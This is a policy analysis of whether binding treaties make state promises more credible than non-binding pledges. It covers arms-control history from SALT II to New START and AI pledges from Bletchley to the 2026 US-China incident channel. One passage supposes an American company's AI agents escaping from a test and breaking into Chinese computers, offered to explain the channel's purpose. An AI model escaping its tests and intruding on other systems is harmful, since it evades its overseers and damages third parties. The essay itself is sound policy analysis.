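The figure for agreements with more than two parties supports Martin, but the figure for defence does not, unless most defence agreements are routine. Treaties are a small minority in human rights too, although Hathaway's account suggests they should dominate there. The figure for extradition probably has a legal explanation. American courts and scholars have disagreed about whether a president can hand someone over to a foreign state under an executive agreement, so a Senate treaty is safer.

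That last case is a problem for reading the choice as a signal, because a president who picks a treaty to protect extraditions from legal challenge tells the partner nothing about sincerity. Sometimes the president does not really choose. Nyarko cites examples, collected by Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison, of important agreements that began as executive agreements and became treaties under pressure from the Senate, including SALT II, an arms agreement with the Soviet Union. The Soviets could have learned from this that senators cared about the agreement, but not that the president was unusually committed to it.

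### Signed but not yet ratified

States often sign a treaty before ratifying it, so researchers can also compare the same text before and after it fully binds. Martin describes a 2007 study by Yoram Haftel of bilateral investment treaties, which commit two countries to protecting each other's investors. Developing countries sign these treaties to attract foreign companies. Haftel found that investment responded only to treaties that both countries had ratified.

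This is some of the better evidence that binding form affects what outsiders believe, because companies were risking money and the text was the same at signature and ratification. It also counts against the idea that most of a treaty's credibility comes from the public signature. But ratification changes more than legal status. Most of the treaties in Guzman's survey that sent disputes to a third party were investment treaties, so ratification may have given companies access to a tribunal. They may have valued the tribunal more than the legal duty, and the AI accident treaty would not have a tribunal. Countries that ratify may also be more serious about attracting investors than those that only sign.

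Martin reads Haftel's result as a sign that these treaties work more by committing governments than by signalling their intentions. That doesn't quite follow, because ratification takes effort and could therefore be the signal that companies were waiting for.

### Signing for another audience

James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011) that joining a treaty can signal something other than an intention to comply. On their account, some authoritarian governments signed the United Nations convention without intending to stop torturing people. By signing it and then openly violating it, they showed their opponents at home how determined they were to stay in power.

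The signal works only if violating the treaty is dangerous for the government, since otherwise any government could send it. On this argument, breaching a treaty does have consequences, but some of the worst violators will still join. Membership can then indicate that a government is willing to bear those consequences rather than that it intends to comply.

It is hard to say how far this extends beyond torture. A government that wants to frighten its opponents gains from openly violating a torture treaty, but it would gain much less from publicizing that it had hidden an AI accident. Still, a partner should ask who else the government might be trying to impress before taking its signature as a promise to comply.

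### Why it matters who chose to join

Studies of whether treaties change behaviour have to separate screening (which states join) from constraint (how joining changes what they do). A partner deciding whether to trust a particular government may not need to separate them, because membership is useful information if members keep the treaty's rules far more often than non-members.

But this information depends on governments being free to stay out. Suppose there are 100 governments. Without a treaty, half would report 80% of their AI accidents and the other half would report 30%. Joining a treaty would raise either figure by 10 points. If only the more open half joins, members report 90% and non-members 30%. A partner can learn a lot from that 60-point gap, even though the treaty caused only 10 points of it.

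Now suppose that diplomatic pressure gets all 100 governments to join. The open half still reports 90% of its accidents, and the secretive half now reports 40%. More accidents come to light, which is a gain. But a partner can no longer tell from membership which kind of government it is dealing with, and anyone who expected every new member to report 90% would find that half of them report far less.

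A campaign to turn an AI declaration into a treaty could have the same result. If a government chooses the treaty freely, its partners may learn that it was likely to comply anyway. If its partners have to push it into signing, they can count on at most the constraint the treaty adds, which may not be much for a government that badly wants to hide its accidents.

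## What happened to arms-control promises with and without treaty form

The statistical studies rarely include governments that made only a pledge. Arms control has examples of both treaties and pledges, often between the same governments and on the same subject. There are too few cases to measure the effect of legal form, and they differ in many other ways. But several of these promises became inconvenient to a government that had made them, which is when a difference between treaties and pledges should appear.

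### What officials say they prefer

Most people who negotiate agreements believe it matters whether an agreement is legally binding. Bradley and colleagues interviewed American officials, who generally preferred binding agreements when they wanted the other side to be more likely to do its part. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said her office preferred binding agreements for sharing information because they put more emphasis on the commitment. A government lawyer said the United States had made agreements binding when it wanted the other country to pay attention to them.

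The agencies' own practice is better evidence than these opinions. The Environmental Protection Agency makes most of its foreign agreements non-binding because it often has no dedicated funding and does not want to remain obligated if Congress cuts its budget. It would have no reason to take this precaution if it thought treaties and pledges were equally easy to break.

The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers tend to sign non-binding memoranda with China, India, Russia and other countries where the relationship is less developed. They treat these as a way to build trust, and a binding agreement may come later. They hold back partly because a binding agreement would also oblige the United States to help those partners. But if binding form made doubtful partners reliable, the lawyers might be expected to insist on it with the countries they trusted least. So if the binding antitrust agreements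 have a better record, this is partly because of which countries sign them, as it was with the IMF's rule on foreign payments.

Most of these agreements are technical, and neither side has much to gain by cheating. Nuclear weapons are a harder test.

### One promise in two forms

In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, Bush offered to put this in writing but thought a handshake would be enough. President Vladimir Putin welcomed the cuts but wanted a treaty, partly, as Bradley and colleagues report, to make sure the United States was firmly committed. The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* adds that Putin hoped to preserve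 some parity and predictability between the two arsenals.

Pentagon officials opposed any binding limit because they wanted to be able to raise or lower American forces as threats changed. Secretary of State Colin Powell favoured one, believing it would help Putin with critics at home. In March 2002 Bush accepted Powell's view, saying there had to be "a document that outlives both of us". That month Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Powell to insist on the Senate's right to vote on any agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, they saw "no constitutional alternative" to a treaty.

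Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002. It limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, the same range Bush had already announced. Governments have seldom made such similar promises both with and without a treaty.

PBS (2002), the American public broadcaster, described the treaty as a clear success for Putin, but Russia had given up a lot for it. Russian negotiators had wanted a limit of 1,500 warheads, strict counting rules and the destruction of the warheads that each side removed, and they got none of these. The treaty had no inspections and relied on those of START I, an earlier treaty that was due to expire in 2009. Either side could leave on three months' notice. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was to expire. According to NTI, an American nuclear security group, the United States kept what it wanted most, the freedom to decide what to do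 with the warheads it took out of service. Russia had accepted weaker terms in exchange for a binding treaty, which is the trade that Guzman and Meyer described.

The United States and Russia carried out the 2002 Moscow Treaty smoothly until New START replaced it in February 2011. But both presidents had announced cuts before signing it, so the simplest explanation is that the two governments wanted smaller arsenals anyway.

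The Senate approved the binding version 95 to 0, which showed Moscow that the cuts had support well beyond the White House. That signal had some value, but it fits Goldsmith and Posner's argument that the information comes from the vote. The vote was also easy to win because the treaty required so little. Several senators complained that it had no schedule for the cuts and no way to verify them, but still supported it.

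### Promises that nobody had to ratify

The Helsinki Final Act is the usual example of a pledge that mattered. The Soviet government signed it in 1975 mainly because it wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. In return it agreed to passages on human rights that few Western officials expected it to honour, and for more than a decade it mostly didn't. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report violations of the Act. The police arrested him the following February, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp.

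However, dissidents across Eastern Europe continued to cite the Helsinki Final Act, and Western governments raised it at a series of review conferences. Bradley and colleagues note that many people believe it was an important cause of the fall of the Soviet Union. But the Soviet economy was also failing, and Mikhail Gorbachev chose to reform the system and not to hold Eastern Europe by force. Nobody can say with much confidence how much of this would have happened without the Act.

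The Soviet Union had also made many of the Helsinki Act's promises in a treaty, which makes it easier to judge what treaty form would have added. It ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1973 and violated that too. When Czechoslovak dissidents launched their movement Charter 77, they cited both the covenant and the Helsinki Act. The binding covenant gave them another document to quote but did not visibly improve their treatment. The advantage of Helsinki was probably the review conferences, where Western delegations could confront Soviet ones in front of thirty-three other governments.

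A binding Helsinki agreement might have been impossible to conclude. The United States had never recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and a treaty on European borders would have been very hard to get through the Senate.

The nuclear initiatives of 1991 were even less formal. That September, a few weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Bush asked the Soviet Union to respond, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar steps. Nobody signed anything, and there were no inspections. By contrast, the two countries took nine years to negotiate START I, which they signed in July 1991 and which came into force in December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

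Washington worried most that short-range weapons would end up in the wrong hands as the Soviet Union broke apart. The initiatives succeeded on that count. By May 1992 Moscow had moved the short-range weapons in the other Soviet republics back to Russia, and by that summer the United States had withdrawn its own ground-launched and naval ones. But Moscow was at least as afraid of losing control of its weapons, so it had little temptation to cheat on this part of the promise.

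Russia had more reason to cheat on its promise to destroy the weapons once they were safely on its territory. American officials have said since 2004 that Russia may not have finished destroying them, especially its army's weapons. Russia says it kept its word, and without inspections or agreed figures neither side can prove its case. Putting the promise in a treaty would not have solved this unless the treaty also provided for inspectors, which the Moscow Treaty did not.

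### The promise to Ukraine

People often cite the Budapest Memorandum as proof that only a treaty is worth having. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the memorandum, signed in December 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. In exchange, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and by June 1996 it had sent the last warheads to Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

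Governments disagree about whether the Budapest Memorandum is binding. Ukraine says it is and registered it with the United Nations in 2014. American officials have described the parallel memorandum for Belarus as a political commitment. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to defend Ukraine like the one the United States owed its NATO allies.

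The legal status of the Budapest Memorandum probably made little difference to Russia's decision to seize Crimea, because Russia had made the same promise in two treaties. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state's territory. In 1997 Russia and Ukraine also signed a friendship treaty in which they recognized each other's borders. Both parliaments approved it, and it was still in force when Russian troops took Crimea. Since those treaties did not stop Russia, a third would have been unlikely to. Russia seems to have expected to gain more from taking Crimea than it would lose by breaking either kind of promise.

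No other state had promised to fight for Ukraine. The United States and the United Kingdom had promised to consult if questions arose about the commitments, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. These promises were fairly easy to keep because they required so little. A stronger commitment might have deterred Russia, but that would have meant promising to do more, not just changing the legal form, and Washington was unwilling to go that far with or without a treaty.

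### The Iran deal

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and admit inspectors, while the United States and other powers agreed to lift sanctions. The parties did not sign the document, and the State Department told Congress it was only a political commitment. According to Bradley and colleagues, the Obama administration insisted on this form so it could conclude the deal without asking Congress for approval. Majorities in both houses voted against the deal but could not stop it.

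In March 2015, four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" an agreement that Congress had not approved. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking it would violate international law.

President Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages, citing the American exit. Iran had therefore kept a non-binding promise for more than three years. This is decent evidence that inspections and sanctions relief can sustain a pledge, at least while the other side keeps its own commitments.

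Obama had nowhere near the 67 votes he would have needed, if every senator voted, to make the Iran nuclear deal a treaty, so the real alternative was probably no agreement at all. It is also doubtful that treaty form alone would have stopped Trump from leaving. He left two arms-control treaties that the Senate had approved, and he didn't ask the Senate first. These were the INF Treaty on missiles and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over its members' territory. A treaty with Iran might have delayed the exit by only a few months.

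On the other hand, many Republicans would have liked any deal that won two-thirds of the Senate, so a Republican president would have had less to gain by leaving it. The outcome fits Martin's theory, because the lack of a legislative vote was an accurate warning that the promise might not last.

One part of the Iran nuclear deal was binding. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, lifted UN sanctions but included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. If a participant complained that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

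The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because it had already left the deal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as invalid. Binding law had added a penalty that the parties had agreed on in advance and that Iran's friends could not block, which was more substantial than a notice period. But the resolution contained no comparable penalty for the United States when it left. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites by the time the sanctions returned, so the penalty had also failed to save the deal.

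### A treaty that ended by the rules

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with each side's inspectors watching the other, and inspections continued until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. American intelligence officials believe development of the missile began in the mid-2000s, after inspections ended in 2001. The timing suggests that inspections had mattered more than the legal obligation, which had not changed. But Russia's interests had changed too, because several of its neighbours now had missiles of this kind and Russia was not allowed to have them.

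The United States also had other reasons to leave. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave the six months' notice that the withdrawal clause required, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the American military tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The United States therefore seems to have observed the notice period, but the most important legal difference between a treaty and a declaration produced a delay of only a few months.

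Treaty form may have been more useful before the exit. Washington spent about five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance, and its NATO allies eventually endorsed its accusation of a breach. The precise limits in the text helped Washington make its case, but a declaration could have contained the same limits. It is harder to know whether the allies would have cared as much about a breach of a declaration.

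After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had not deployed them first. NATO dismissed the offer, saying Russia had already deployed the banned missile. In August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced, with immediate effect, that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the promise.

### New START before and after it expired

New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests* (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026) reports that inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington openly wanted its defeat in Ukraine. Russia still promised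 to keep to the numerical limits. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) describes this as a voluntary commitment and says the United States announced it would act similarly.

In Moscow's view, then, the limits changed from a treaty obligation into a pledge with three years left to run. Washington considered the suspension unlawful and the treaty still binding on Russia. The State Department judged in early 2025 that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. If the legal obligation had been holding Russia back, its arsenal should have grown well past the limits after the suspension.

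This is some evidence that the pledge held, but it isn't strong. Nobody can count another country's deployed warheads accurately without inspections, and Russia was fighting an expensive war. The pledge also used the treaty's definitions and end date.

New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used. In September 2025 Putin publicly offered to keep the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. On 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that it had received no formal reply. It concluded that the two sides were no longer bound by any obligations or "symmetrical declarations".

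According to Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026), American and Russian envoys in Abu Dhabi had worked out a deal under which both sides would observe New START's terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new treaty. An American official said this would have to be a "handshake" deal, and two of the sources cautioned that both presidents still had to approve it. The White House press secretary had said she was not aware of any deal. Trump wrote that experts should work on a new treaty instead of extending a badly negotiated one.

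Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed an understanding that both sides would act responsibly and start talks soon. But when reporters asked about observing the limits informally, he said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere". A week after the treaty expired, TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency, reported that the Foreign Ministry's position had not changed.

The two governments never publicly agreed that they had made a promise, let alone what it was. The lack of binding form doesn't fully explain this. Putin's 2025 offer was also non-binding, but anyone could read it and see which numbers it covered. The handshake had no agreed text and no public support from either president. Lipson argued that a promise like that is easy to escape.

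Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein, two American arms-control analysts, doubted that the understanding would restrain anyone. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), they point out that it included no verification or agreed definitions, so each side could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon. Lewis expected that American submarines might go back to sea carrying more warheads, and that the Russians would not know.

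Informal limits on nuclear weapons are easier to imagine than Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov suggested. The United States never ratified SALT II, the arms agreement it signed with the Soviet Union in 1979, but it kept to the main limits until November 1986, when the Reagan administration, which accused Moscow of violations, deliberately exceeded one of them. The arrangement lasted about seven years, partly because the signed text had detailed definitions and each side could count the other's missile launchers by satellite. Satellites are much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile.

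The six months ran out in August 2026 without a new treaty. Kommersant's account of the anniversary, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reports that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue in the current conditions. A few days earlier, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, had said the United States had not officially announced any increase in its warheads. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026), he added that Washington had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads quickly and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. In September, Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

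Trump's main objection to extending New START was that it did not limit China, whose arsenal has grown from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads since 2020 by the American count. China says its arsenal is too small for it to join the negotiations. These interests explain the end of the limits better than legal form does. A treaty with a fixed expiry date gives its parties a natural time to leave, and by February 2026 the United States wanted a different deal.

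While it worked, New START mostly gave the two countries information, through inspections, exchanges of data and agreed definitions. In principle they could have had all of this without a treaty. The non-binding Iran deal gave inspectors extensive access, and the Stockholm Document of 1986, also non-binding, let European states inspect one another's military exercises. But Washington and Moscow have opened their strategic nuclear bases to each other's inspectors only under treaties. One likely reason is that inspectors on a foreign missile base need legal protection, such as immunity from arrest. American aviation officials similarly told Bradley and colleagues that they use binding agreements when they send staff to train people abroad, partly because the staff need binding waivers of liability.

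Helping inspectors gain access to sites may be the most valuable thing treaty form did in any of these cases. It made little visible difference to whether a determined government kept its word.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no time frame for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations on reducing their arsenals. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

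*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the sentence about nuclear war to a statement that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev made in Geneva in 1985. The leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. Croucher treats the sentence as worthless, which is a little unfair because a conventional invasion doesn't break a promise about nuclear war. Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine but has not used them.

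Even a government that plans to build more warheads loses nothing by signing the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and this is its main weakness. The United States and the Soviet Union issued it in 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. Five nuclear powers repeated it in 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine and New START broke down. Making the statement binding would not help much, because it requires so little.

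The promise of a dialogue is easier to check, but Croucher notes that it has no date, venue or agenda. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1987, when they agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The following year they agreed to notify each other through these centres at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. That agreement is binding, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices.

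It is the closest precedent in this history for the 48-hour promise about AI accidents, and a partly encouraging one. A government about to test a missile has a strong reason to warn its rival, which might otherwise mistake the test for an attack, but it may have no such reason to report an embarrassing AI accident.

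## What states have pledged on AI since 2023, and what followed

Governments have made many joint promises about AI since 2023, almost all of them non-binding. These promises have a much shorter record than the arms-control pledges, and some are only weeks old. But several named an action and a date, so outsiders can check whether the signatories did what they promised.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

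Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point.

The Lima statement committed the United States to nothing new. In 2022 the American, British and French governments had already promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, while the 2022 wording would also cover the software that warns a president of incoming missiles.

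China's agreement was the new part. That May, an American official had publicly asked China to match the Western commitment. In September, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a blueprint on military AI that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, but two months later Xi accepted much the same principle in a meeting with Biden.

Neither government announced any change to its nuclear command as a result. In December 2024 Biden signed a defence law stating that AI should not weaken the rule that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. But Congress had been working on that bill for months, so the Lima pledge probably didn't prompt it.

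Biden left office nine weeks after his meeting with Xi. Donald Trump could have dropped their statement by announcing that he no longer stood by it, but he doesn't seem to have done so. This is only weak evidence that a pledge can outlast the president who made it, because presidents have little temptation to break this one. Hardly any would want a computer to decide whether to start a nuclear war. A promise about the AI that advises a president would be a better test, but Biden and Xi left that out.

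### A channel for AI incidents

The closest real counterpart to the 48-hour promise about AI accidents dates from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for incidents. China's official list of outcomes, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both items in nearly the same words.

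Since both governments published the agreement, neither can easily deny it. But they promised much less than either draft of the accident agreement would require. They agreed to set up a line but have not publicly promised to report anything on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the channel, said either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), but that ability would not oblige either side to send them.

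It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House announcement did not define which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes reports that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In their 1988 agreement on missile launches, Washington and Moscow specified what to report and when, so a government that broke the agreement would have had trouble denying the breach. Without such terms, it is hard to see what would count as breaking the U.S.-China arrangement.

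The channel could still be useful without a duty to report. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, Washington would have a strong reason to call Beijing quickly to explain that this was not an attack. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he seems to have had such cases in mind. Washington would have much less reason to call if the accident stayed inside the company's own data centre.

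Biden and Xi agreed on an earlier AI dialogue in November 2023, but officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva the following May. China's government now calls the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also welcomed it but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

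### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told NBC that they both favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

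The Chinese state news agency's report, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor an agreement about military decisions. It quotes Xi only on the general principle. Here are the two governments' accounts of both meetings:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next meeting by November | An "AI Dialogue", next meeting in November |
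| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No mention of this |
| Guardrails (November) | Both leaders favoured at least a minimum, which they did not define | No mention of this |
| Military decisions (November) | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention of this; Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control |

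The accounts match closely on what officials negotiated in advance for September, apart from the name. (In the Chinese report on Shenzhen, Trump talks about "super intelligence" and Xi about "artificial intelligence".) They differ on what the leaders reportedly agreed in conversation.

China's silence doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. Official summaries leave a lot out, and Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described. But if Washington accused China of letting AI launch a strike, Beijing could reply that it had only endorsed a general principle. The New START handshake had the same weakness, and a treaty is not the only way to fix it. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration about nuclear war on the same day in the same city, so Trump and Xi could have put a sentence about military AI in writing if both had wanted to.

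Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first statement would seem to rule out some guns that American warships have carried for decades, while the second probably would not. These guns can fire at incoming missiles without a human ordering each shot. Being "involved" is also a low standard, since it would cover an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice.

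If Bessent is right, though, the principle from Lima has survived the change of president and spread from nuclear weapons to military action in general, under an administration that disliked much of what Biden did. But neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one refers to the Lima statement, and Bessent presented the agreement as Trump's achievement. That suggests the principle survived because Trump found it useful, not because anyone in Washington felt bound by Biden's word. If so, a foreign partner should expect the next president to decide anew whether to keep it.

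Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions broke no promise about safety, and Bessent argued that keeping humans in charge of military operations had nothing to do with competition. But they show that Washington did not expect agreement about AI risks to reduce their rivalry.

### What followed the Bletchley summit

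The first large multilateral pledge was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to focus on "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and on building policies to deal with them. They also resolved to support an international network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024.

The Bletchley states did meet again, in Seoul in May 2024. At Bletchley, the British government had announced an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's panel published an interim version before the Seoul summit and the first full version in January 2025. The report would probably not exist without the Bletchley summit, at least not with nominees from some thirty countries. Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes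 in the same week as the Bletchley declaration, but Britain's grew out of a taskforce it had set up months earlier.

All these results are cases of coordination. A government gains little by skipping a summit or sabotaging a scientific report, so a declaration was enough to produce them.

The governments did less well at keeping a harder promise. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks, the levels of danger at which a model would need extra safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Neither the statement from that summit nor the declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris in November 2026 contained any thresholds. Nobody seems to have accused any particular government of breaking its word. This is understandable, because the promise was a shared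 ambition to develop proposals, and no single state had to produce anything.

### How companies kept their promises

The companies' promise in Seoul was easier to check. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

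METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, the month after the deadline. All twelve were among the twenty signatories, so 60% had kept their promise. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't have caused those three. Nine of the other seventeen signatories had published one.

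The timing suggests that the pledge affected some of the nine. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI all published in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. Without the pledge, six companies in three countries would have been unlikely to finish such a document in the same month. Some of what they published was thin. xAI's draft applied only to future systems it was not yet developing. The company promised a revised version within three months and missed that deadline too.

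The eight companies that had not published suffered no obvious harm. Most were less prominent than the twelve that had, which fits the idea that companies with more of a reputation to protect take more care to keep their word.

The most public accusation of a breach came in August 2025, when sixty British MPs and peers signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. It accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without the usual safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. The company denied violating the commitments.

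It is hard to say who was right, because the commitments set no deadline for such reports. The companies had promised "public transparency" about how they carried out their other commitments, with exceptions for sensitive commercial information. Google could argue that a report three weeks late is still transparent. The lawmakers could reply that the public was already using the model, so the report came too late to be much use. This illustrates Lipson's point about vague promises. Making the commitment legally binding would not have settled the argument unless it also set a deadline.

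The letter may have had some effect. Google published a safety report on its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day the model launched in November 2025. But by then European Union law also required such companies to document their models, so embarrassment over the Seoul promise is only one possible reason. Part of that promise has also become law in California, which in September 2025 passed a requirement that the largest developers publish safety frameworks. This is the route from pledge to statute that Schachter described.

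In September 2026 leading American AI companies made a further set of promises, this time to the White House. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that this accord lets the companies decide how much oversight they face. The accord could show whether voluntary promises lead to action, though it is too recent to show much yet. It can't show whether governments believe each other's pledges, because it is not a promise between states. Even if the companies keep every promise, the lesson for states would be limited, because the White House can pressure a company in ways that no foreign ministry can pressure another state.

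### Two calls in the autumn of 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among the original signatories.

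The leaders listed what ought to happen. Companies should test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. Governments should share reports of serious safety incidents. Members of the United Nations should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification, and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

Some of these proposals would be very demanding if anyone carried them out. But the signatories promised almost nothing themselves, and the strongest verb they used about the new institution was "explore". Most of them also have no frontier AI company, so mandatory testing would mainly burden American and Chinese firms. A government gives up little by calling for limits on another country's industry, so the call does little to show that the government is committed.

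Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced another declaration, known as the Paris Call. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), does contain promises. Policymakers committed to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers committed to building mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

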